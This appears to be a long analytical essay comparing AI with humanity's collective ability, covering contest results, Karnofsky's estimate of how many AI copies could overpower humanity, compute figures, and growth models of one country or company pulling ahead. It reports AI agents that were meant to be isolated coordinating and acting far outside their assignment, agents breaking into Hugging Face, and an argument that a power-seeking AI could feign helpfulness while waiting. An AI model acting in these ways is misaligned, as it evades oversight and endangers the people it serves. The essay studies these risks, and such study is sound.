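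The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is a useful test because it shows the whole spread of individual results. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had scored 100 percent, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. NDTV counted seven perfect scores among the 666 human contestants, who are some of the world's best young mathematicians. The AI systems therefore outscored about 99 percent of the contestants and tied with the other seven. Nobody can score above full marks, so the contest can't show whether the systems were better than those seven.

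### Against teams and crowds

Contests between AI and teams are rarer. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the leading programming contest for universities, teams of three students share one computer for five hours. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 final and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

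The one-problem margin may matter more than it seems to. Google DeepMind, whose own system also took part, reported that no university team solved Problem C. If that is right, the teams together solved at most 11 different problems, and OpenAI's system solved more than all of them combined. The result doesn't show that the system would have beaten the teams if they had cooperated, because teams in a contest can't share ideas. With five hours to work together on Problem C alone, the finalists might well have solved it.

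How much cooperation adds depends heavily on how people organise it, as a 1999 chess game illustrates. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They discussed the position online, heard recommendations from a few strong young players, and chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

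So at chess, under those rules, one man was more capable than a crowd of thousands. A vote picks the most popular move, which may not be the best one anyone found, and most of the voters were far weaker than their advisers. Yet the crowd played much better than its average member would have, and Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game. An AI that beat a crowd like this would have surpassed what humanity can do when badly coordinated. That is some way short of the collective threshold, though people might not manage to coordinate any better in an emergency.

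Crowds do better at forecasting because averaging cancels out many individual errors. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) compared the combined forecasts of twelve language models on 31 yes-or-no questions with those of 925 people and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. With so few questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the models are now very old. Its findings on combining human and machine forecasts may last longer. Two of the models improved their forecasts after seeing the human crowd's median, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts did better still. Even when a machine crowd equals a human one, the two together can beat either alone, as long as they make different mistakes.

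### Problems that everyone had been free to try

No contest has put AI against humanity working together. The closest test is a long-open problem, because everyone who has tried to solve it has failed, including the most talented people and those who could build on others' partial results through journals and seminars. Nobody had to organise this effort for the test, and it involved the institutions people normally use to combine their abilities. An AI that solves such a problem has done something that humanity had the opportunity to do and had not done.

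Mathematics is the best field for such tests, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and a proof had carried a million-dollar prize for the last quarter of a century.

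We can't infer from one famous problem how often AI succeeds where people have failed, because AI's failures seldom make the news. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October are more informative because we know roughly how many problems the model attempted. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave the unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them, or roughly 9 percent. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, but this hardly changes the figure.

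Any success on these problems, including the AI's 9 percent, puts it ahead of humanity on this list, because humanity's score was zero. The list is unfair to humans because it leaves out everything they have already solved. Suppose two mathematicians are equally able, and each can solve 10 percent of any set of problems. The first tries 4,000 problems and solves 400. The second tries the remaining 3,600 and solves 360. The second mathematician leads 360 to zero on those 3,600 problems only because they went second.

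People presumably solved the easier problems first, so a machine that can solve 9 percent of what is left must be better than the second mathematician in the example. The machine also worked through its list mostly one prompt at a time, while the human record covers many years. But the 9 percent includes partial progress, which mathematicians make on open problems all the time. A fairer test, which nobody has run, would give AI and the world's mathematicians a few thousand new problems on the same day, with equal time and no access to each other's work.

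People also hadn't tried equally hard on every problem. Everyone was free to attempt both the Riemann hypothesis and a minor question at the end of a forgotten paper. A great many capable people tried the first, but it's possible that only the paper's author and a couple of students ever spent a week on the second. Solving such a minor question may show only that AI can keep working at low cost. This is still useful, since mathematics has far more questions than mathematicians, but it measures the limits of human attention more than those of human ability. The 372 successes would need sorting by how much work people had put in beforehand, which the literature seldom records because failed attempts mostly go unpublished.

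### Who was on the machine's side

Even in the clearest AI victories, people contributed to the AI's side. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is hard to say what either would have achieved alone. The proof shows that a mathematician with Claude could do what all mathematicians without it had not done. One person gained enormously in ability, and the rest of the profession fell behind that person as much as behind the machine. OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence about AI by itself, since a single prompt leaves little room for guidance, though people still chose the problems.

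Humans also contribute less visibly, because language models learn from what people have written. A model that attacks an old problem draws on much of the mathematics that earlier generations worked out. That doesn't make the result less impressive, since every human mathematician also learns from books. But it does mean that the model was competing only with living mathematicians, and not with humanity's accumulated work. Both sides used that work, though the model had access to nearly all of it.

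The larger gap is in what the tests cover. Everything described so far happens on a computer, and nearly all of it is software, mathematics or AI research. Answers in these fields are relatively easy to check, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. No comparable test exists for building a power station, running a hospital, negotiating a treaty or keeping a large organisation going for ten years. Humanity's advantage over a single person is greatest in such work, because it requires many people in many places, with trust and legal authority as well as knowledge. AI has exceeded humanity's past record on some problems in mathematics, but these tests could not detect whether it has crossed the collective threshold in general.

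### The argument that intelligence grows socially

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers with ties to Google, reject the picture of one machine against humanity. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they argue that intelligence has always grown through new forms of social organisation. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language let people pass on knowledge so that nobody had to rediscover it all, and writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and the system as a whole was more intelligent than he was.

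They see the same pattern inside AI models. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chains often read like a debate between speakers with different points of view who question and correct each other. Nobody had trained the models to do this. When developers rewarded models only for correct answers, the debates became more common, and when the researchers strengthened the debates, the models became more accurate. Evans and colleagues call this a "society of thought". They conclude that the next intelligence explosion will come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, in shifting combinations they call "centaurs", and that a single godlike machine may never exist.

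The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this account rather well, since a person and an AI produced it together, drawing on centuries of other people's mathematics. The argument also supports comparing AI with groups, because if human intelligence is already collective, a test against one person doesn't compare AI with human intelligence.

It is weaker as a reason to think humans will keep up. The experiments on reasoning models suggest that one model can simulate a debate by itself, and so get some of the benefits of a group without any people. Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in the future society to be non-biological. Such a society could overtake humanity just as a single machine could, and might do so faster, because AI agents can copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results.

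They answer that humans "remain in the loop", and propose institutions to keep it that way. An AI in a labour department might audit a company's hiring software, and a court's AI might check the government's. These proposals are sensible, but they describe what people should build, and nothing in the history of intelligence guarantees that people will build it. That history may even suggest the opposite. The Sumerian scribe was also in the loop, and the accounting system depended on him every day, but he neither understood what it did nor had much say in it.

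## Calculations of whether AI systems could defeat all of humanity

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He estimated how many copies of an advanced AI its developer could run, and concluded that there might be enough to overpower all of humanity. His argument is unusual because it assumes the AI is no smarter than people. Each copy can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, so AI could reach the collective threshold through numbers alone, without first passing the individual one.

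Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which goes well beyond disenfranchisement in Bales's sense. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and considers whether those systems could win. He doesn't argue in the post that AI would want to do this, but he thinks that if it could win, people should worry even before anyone has worked out what goals AI will have.

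### Karnofsky's sum

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky compares this with Windows, which cost Microsoft a lot to develop but costs a user very little to run. Whoever trains the first human-level AI should therefore have enough computing power to run a very large number of copies.

He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such an AI might need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that one copy uses 10^14 FLOP per second, so the computing that trained the model could run it for:

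10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of running time, enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this many copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves. They would also equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

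If each copy had the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, together they could earn enough to rent computers for more copies. They could also find ways to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky thought they could quickly number in the billions and have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He asked readers to imagine a planet of highly skilled people, about as numerous as humanity, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

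The footnotes show how rough the inputs are. Karnofsky assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. He also assumes that training it takes about ten times the computing power available by then under Cotra's central estimate, and that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. With her figure for running a copy, the computing power used for the same training run would be enough for 30 million copies. He says that using all her central estimates would strengthen his case, but they also imply that human-level AI arrives later. Oddly, in this calculation, the harder human-level AI is to train, the more copies its developer can run once it exists.

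A developer might also have spent its whole budget on training and have no money left to run copies of the model. Karnofsky answered that investors who had paid for a speculative project would surely pay as much again once it had worked. That seems right, though raising the money might delay the copies by some months.

### The sum with 2026 figures

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, far less than the 10^30 FLOP Karnofsky assumed. By his estimate of the compute each copy needs, that would run only about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the staff of one large company. But training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate one would reach 10^30 FLOP around 2030, several years earlier than he supposed.

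The figure of 160,000 also understates what a developer could run today, because the leading companies have far more computing power than they use for any one training run. A better estimate starts from all their chips. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 7 million workers, counting only tasks that AI can already do.

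Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI generates about 19 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. It then converted a day of human work into tokens in two ways. The first used the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. The second used METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million people is a compromise between the two methods, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

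Karnofsky's guess about how much computing power each copy would need has held up well. At 10^14 FLOP per second per copy, the chips in Epoch AI's estimate could run about 1.2 million copies around the clock. If each copy did three eight-hour shifts a day, together they would do the work of 3.5 million people, half of Epoch AI's figure. If each copy needed 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate for the human brain, the chips could run only about 100,000 copies.

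The estimate of 7 million workers also leaves out the chips that OpenAI uses for research and training. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, for running models. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If OpenAI used all of them to run copies, it would have about 25 million workers, nearly as many as there are software engineers in the world. The number should be higher by the end of 2026, since OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on computing that year.

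Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, get a similar result for a single leading developer. They assume 10 trillion tokens a day and 500,000 tokens per day of a researcher's work, which is equivalent to 20 million researchers. Their range is 2 million to 200 million.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing at 10 to 15 percent. All the world's AI chips could therefore do the work of roughly 170 to 250 million people, or about 4 percent of the working-age population. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million is a fair estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025, but he expected one developer to have that many.

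The table shows how the counts change if a copy costs ten or a hundred times more to run. The first two rows use Karnofsky's running cost and count copies that run for a year. The other two use Epoch AI's method and count human-equivalent workers.

| Computing available | Cost as estimated | Ten times the cost | A hundred times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's imagined training run | 300 million | 30 million | 3 million |
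| Largest known training run | 160,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 25 million | 2.5 million | 250,000 |
| All the world's AI chips, end of 2025 | 200 million | 20 million | 2 million |

A hundredfold higher cost would shrink the AI population from the size of a large country's to the size of a city's, though it might not stay that small for long. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows about 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also counts improvements in software, and finds that the number of copies could grow 25-fold a year if developers kept the models' ability fixed. Growth would make up for a hundredfold higher cost in just under four years at the slower rate and in about 17 months at the faster rate, which would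 turn 200 million workers into 5 billion in a year. Developers would probably use much of the gain to run more capable models instead, so there would be fewer copies than these rates imply.

Estimates for later years vary even more. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates that between 60,000 and 400 million digital minds could be active at once by 2030 under one moderate scenario for the supply of chips. The estimate depends on whether people devote 0.01 or 0.1 percent of computing to such minds, and whether a mind needs as much computing as a small language model or a human brain. These inputs are too uncertain to put much weight on any particular number of copies. The calculation does show that there could plausibly be millions of AI workers, and that their number can grow far faster than the human population.

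### The cost of thinking for longer

Karnofsky wrote before reasoning models arrived. These models often do better the longer they think, so they can be expensive to run. If the first human-level AI reaches that level only by thinking for a long time, its developer might be able to afford to run only a small number of slow copies, far fewer than the population of a country.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used a METR chart to estimate the cost of using AI for work that would take a person an hour. The models' lowest rates ranged from $0.40 to $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Close to the limits of their ability, models often cost 10 to 100 times their lowest rate. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks that would take a person an hour and a half, and failed half of them. At $0.40 an hour, 300 million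 copies working eight hours a day would cost about $1 billion a day. At $350 an hour, they would cost $840 billion a day, which is more than the world economy produces in a day.

The higher prices are probably overestimates. Ord warns that METR estimated OpenAI's prices from those of an older, more expensive model. He also divides a model's budget per task by its time horizon, although the budget has to cover much longer tasks. Critics who looked only at the tasks that models completed found that, on tasks about as long as their time horizons, models cost about 3 percent as much as people, and that this share had not risen as the models improved. Their figure may be too low, since models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks.

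Diminishing returns seem a more serious problem for Karnofsky's argument than high prices. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people in the contest had spent about $2,500 on each 1 percent gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and found that human labour became the better buy at a budget between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. Below that budget the AI was cheaper, but above it the AI ran out of useful ideas sooner than people did.

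None of the six models is from the newest generation, and newer models might do better, as Opus 5.5's low costs in Jaffe and Sherburn's test suggest. But running a population of identical copies amounts to spending an enormous budget on one model. If the copies keep having the same ideas, the millionth may add very little, and the work of 25 million AI "workers" could be worth much less than that of 25 million different people.

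### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky's comparison of the number of AI systems with the number of humans works only if the AI systems are on the same side, which he assumed in 2022. He has also suggested that AI systems from different developers might have similar goals because people train them in similar ways. However, systems that pursue their goals relentlessly might come into conflict over small differences in those goals.

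By July 2025, Holden Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, which his wife cofounded, and had come to suspect that many of the obstacles to a takeover would lie in getting AI systems at different companies to work together. He offers this guess in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, but he also thinks people would be in a great deal of trouble if nearly all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons. This seems right, because AI systems would need only a common interest in removing people from control, just as wartime allies often cooperate while wanting quite different things after the victory.

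Some AI agents have already coordinated without being told to. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on separate security tests. They were supposed to work in isolation, but Chan and colleagues report that they communicated and acted together far outside their assignment. This makes Karnofsky's assumption harder to dismiss, although the agents all belonged to one company and nothing suggests that they wanted control of anything beyond the test.

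Identical copies can also coordinate badly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team consisted of a project manager and eight programmers. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose whether to prioritize saving lives or limiting costs.

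With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

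Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished software, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they more often left it unfixed because the flaw was outside their part of the job. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task and less on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down what safety required.

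So copies of one model don't automatically act as a single agent. In this study, they did the work the manager gave them but neglected a goal that the whole team shared and no agent was assigned. A plot against humanity might fail in the same way if no agent took charge of it. But the remedy was simply to appoint a leader, which a hostile AI could presumably do too. The study is poor evidence about how hard a plot would be, because it covered only Anthropic's models and all the agents were cooperative. It is better evidence that AI teams can do harm without plotting, and each of these agents might have protected the patients if it had been working alone.

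### Rival owners

Many companies and governments have AI, and they don't trust one another. If one company's AI turned on humanity, the others could use theirs to stop it. Computing figures support this balance-of-power objection. Of the five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks, OpenAI used the most computing power at the end of 2025, followed by Google DeepMind at 1.58 million H100 equivalents, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta at 1 million and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, at 0.62 million. The other four together could run two and a half times as many copies of an AI as OpenAI, and everyone else in the world together could run six to nine times as many.

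Karnofsky called the objection reasonable against many horror stories about AI. But he replied in 2022 that a balance between owners doesn't help if the AI systems on every side have goals that differ from people's and are willing to join forces, because then only the totals for AI and for humans matter. This reply is rather weak because it assumes the AI systems would coordinate, which is the point in dispute. In the 2025 interview he gave the objection more credit. He said that a side with 90 percent of the resources usually wins, and that several responsible companies could have their AI systems detect and counter rogue ones. If only OpenAI's models revolted, 85 to 90 percent of the world's AI computing would be on the other side.

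The objection's main weakness is that the balance between rivals depends on how many AI systems are loyal rather than how many owners there are. Five rival companies that train their models by similar methods might give them all the same flaw, and a company can't defend anyone with AI that doesn't obey it. The balance would also fail if one owner pulled far enough ahead of the rest. If neither happens, rivalry between owners is probably humanity's best protection against the kind of defeat Karnofsky describes, though it does much less to protect people from the owners.

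### Time to respond

People might also notice the danger and stop it early. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. But a civil war divides the population, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and would have a reason to unite against it. They might not unite in time, given how people have handled other global problems.

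People might notice little as an AI gains power. In the interview, Karnofsky argues that an AI that wanted power could do best by being helpful and harmless and waiting while people put it in charge of more and more. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not wait, and this gave people a warning while AI was still fairly easy to contain, but more capable systems may wait longer.

Chan and colleagues think society would have more time if AI became superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it surpassed humans in general. Progress so far resembles this. But they warn that an intelligence explosion could compress years of progress into months, and that people would lose the opportunity and the skill to find problems as AI took over more of the research.

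All the copies run on computers that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky assumes that a large population of AI systems would find some way to protect itself from being switched off, but his calculation provides no evidence for or against this assumption. Most of the copies would also already be working for customers. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, so any large group that stopped working would attract attention within hours. A group that kept working while it plotted would be harder to detect, but it could use only its spare capacity for plotting.

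The large number of AI copies could also help people. Karnofsky said in 2025 that even a few months with roughly human-level AI could provide millions of person-years of work on making later systems safe. With 25 million workers, three months would give about 6 million person-years, many times the work people have ever done on the problem. But the developers would have to use the copies for this work and would need some way to tell whether it was honest.

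## Growth models of one country or company pulling ahead

Rivalry between the owners of AI protects people only while no owner gets far ahead of the others. People have long disagreed about whether one could. A single project that pulled far ahead would leave everyone outside it behind at the same time, including experts and rich countries. If the whole economy sped up together instead, whether people kept up would depend on where they lived and what they owned.

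### One project or the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this for months in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself extremely fast. The motion, according to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against.

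Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the typical case, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny by global standards, then find a big innovation in organising the AI's software. The AI soon improves itself so quickly that it outgrows everyone else. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky allowed that this might take two years instead of a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

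Hanson expected a global takeoff, in which AI improves in many places at once. He thought growth could be fast; in Yudkowsky's summary, the economy might double every month instead of every sixteen years. But he also thought a capable mind needs many good parts, and that no single team could improve them all faster than the rest of the world. A team that kept its discoveries to itself would lose the income from selling them. Even twenty insights in a row, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply its ability only about a million times, which Hanson did not think was enough to take over the world.

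Events since then support Hanson on resources. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $490 million and notes that models have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power. A small, secret team now looks unlikely to win. But Yudkowsky has since said that AI advanced faster and earlier in the 2010s than he had argued in the debate. A rich company or country might still pull away.

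Yudkowsky also pointed out, as Karnofsky did later, that a balance between AI projects might not protect anyone if the AI systems as a group overtook humans and joined forces against them. Hanson answered that AI systems would need laws and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to wreck those institutions by attacking people. Yudkowsky and Hanson could both imagine machines overtaking humanity as a whole, but they disagreed about whether one group would overtake everyone else first.

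### How a fixed lead becomes a bigger one

The winner of such a race might gain what Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technology and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The obvious way to gain this advantage is with weapons. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could gain it through economic growth, without attacking anyone.

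In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger one always stays the same number of times larger. Davidson expects the growth rate itself to rise once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. He illustrates this with the equation:

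Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and k is a constant. On this curve the growth rate at any moment equals k times output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2% | 67% |
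| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 4% | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 10% | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 100% | 98% |

If both had kept growing at 2 percent, the leader's share would still be 67 percent in year 49.

The equation makes the leader's output infinite in year 50, so it can hold only until energy, land or something else runs short. Davidson's argument needs much less than that. Suppose one country's economy is 50 percent larger than another's. At 3 percent growth, it is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path, the follower stays 14 years behind, but growth changes what 14 years is worth. Once economies double every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, which makes it 128 times as large. In general, when both economies double at a steady pace, the leader is larger by a factor of:

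2^(lead in years ÷ doubling time in years)

A lead that never gets any longer can therefore become overwhelming.

### Trade and missing machines

Trade is the first obstacle to one country pulling ahead, because countries that trade heavily grow more like one economy. The largest trading bloc should therefore grow fastest, regardless of which country is largest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it starts with an output of 1 in Davidson's equation, and the rest of the world trades as a single bloc with an output of 3, the US share falls from 25 percent to about 0.5 percent after 33 years. To outgrow the others, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output.

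Davidson finds it quite plausible that the United States would produce more than half of world output if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and if US output grew eightfold compared with everyone else's, the US would produce about 70 percent of the total. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because Britain's share took from 1500 to 1900 to rise from about 1 percent to 8 percent, far short of half. An alliance could reach a majority sooner than the US alone. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5 percent together, though the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left.

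No country makes everything it needs, either. The machines and skills for making advanced chips are spread across many countries, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what companies such as the Dutch machine maker ASML know. Davidson accepts that this would be very expensive. But if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with 60 percent of the total would still have 60 percent. With growth that fast, it might recover within weeks or months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

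Assuming equal losses favors the leader, because the country that leaves loses all its foreign suppliers while the others can still trade with one another. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's to two thirds, a leader with 60 percent of total output would drop to 43 percent and could no longer outgrow the others, so its threat to leave would be much less frightening.

### Copying the leader

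Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion. A leader has to discover new technology, but the countries behind it can copy, buy or steal it. This is partly how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce simply by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with thinking time. Rivals can also train their own models on answers from a model they pay to use, or take a robot apart to see how it works.

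The leading country's own companies would probably do much to spread its technology abroad. Davidson imagines that the United States has the best AI while most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. American companies could earn a great deal by selling their AI's help to, for example, German manufacturers, whose workers would then build advanced robots in Germany. Those robots would build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit, but a single American company could charge a monopoly price and take most of it.

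To stop the technology from spreading, the US government would have to forbid many sales that make Americans richer, and Chinese companies might take the customers. Davidson therefore thinks one country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort. He thinks this effort could come from a US-led bloc that extends its present controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries, or from a small group that has taken over a country in a coup.

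Critics of this argument say Davidson makes copying look too easy. Human engineers need months or years to work out how a product works and build their own version. If the leader advanced a hundred times faster than countries do now, each product would be obsolete before anyone had copied it. Davidson answers that the copiers would also have capable AI, which should speed up copying about as much as it speeds up invention. The two sides disagree about how far the followers' AI would be behind the leader's.

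The Council of Economic Advisers cites a Microsoft report from November 2025, which found that only seven countries had models among the top 200 and that the last of the seven, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. Suppose the leader's economy were also 11 months ahead. It would be only about 1.9 times as large as the follower's if both doubled every year, but about 2,000 times as large if both doubled every month. Diffusion at today's pace could therefore limit a leader's advantage during a moderately fast takeoff, but would do little to limit it during an extremely fast one.

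### From a larger economy to domination

Countries might also refuse to start such a race because of the precedent it would set. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. If this kept happening, only a handful of people would end up ahead. The 51 might foresee this and decide not to exclude anyone.

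Davidson doubts this would hold them back. People take such risks when they stage coups, and a bloc of democracies might expect its shared ideology to hold it together. If the winner were one country, its government could stop part of the population from breaking away. That last argument holds only if the government stays stronger than its richest citizens, which is hard to take for granted in an economy that no longer needs most people's work.

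A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the resources in space, especially if the others saw what was at stake. But even a proportional share would help preserve its lead. Without resources from space, the leader would at some point reach the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. If it had claimed 90 percent of the solar system before then, the others could match its technology and still have much smaller economies.

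None of this guarantees domination in Bostrom's sense. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson deliberately leaves military matters out of his analysis. He has since acknowledged this as a gap in his argument, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' weapons at some point. Even if that is true, the rivals could see it coming, and a nuclear power that expected to become helpless within a few years would have a strong reason to threaten war before then.

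### One company against the world

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow everybody else. This would resemble the local takeoff that Yudkowsky predicted, except that the company would start out rich. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get a temporary lead by being the first to automate its own research, then secure that lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors.

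The monopoly would give it nearly all the world's useful thinking, but it would also need factories, machines and robots. Davidson puts the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company couldn't buy half of that even with $1 trillion a year, so it would have to own machines that build more machines. He supposes that it has $1 trillion of them and nine months before a competitor catches up. If the stock doubles every month, it grows to:

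$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

The company would then own more physical capital than everyone else together. This result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, which is less than half a percent of what the rest of the world has. Reaching $400 trillion would take more than eight and a half years, and the rest of the world's capital would also be growing.

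Davidson now thinks the nine months should instead begin after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving their own software with the chips they already have. The company's AI would then be much more capable, and might design factories that double far more quickly. He therefore finds the scenario more plausible than before, but would still bet against it.

A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can simply refuse sales that would help competitors catch up. But it would depend on others in ways that a large country would not. Firms such as ASML could demand a large part of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with a competitor. The government would also have to let a private company acquire more industrial strength than the state, despite powerful national security reasons to step in. A monthly doubling also seems extremely fast for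 anything made of steel and concrete. To pull ahead, the company would need its suppliers' cooperation, the government's inaction and monthly doublings, all within a year or so.

### Whether growth would explode

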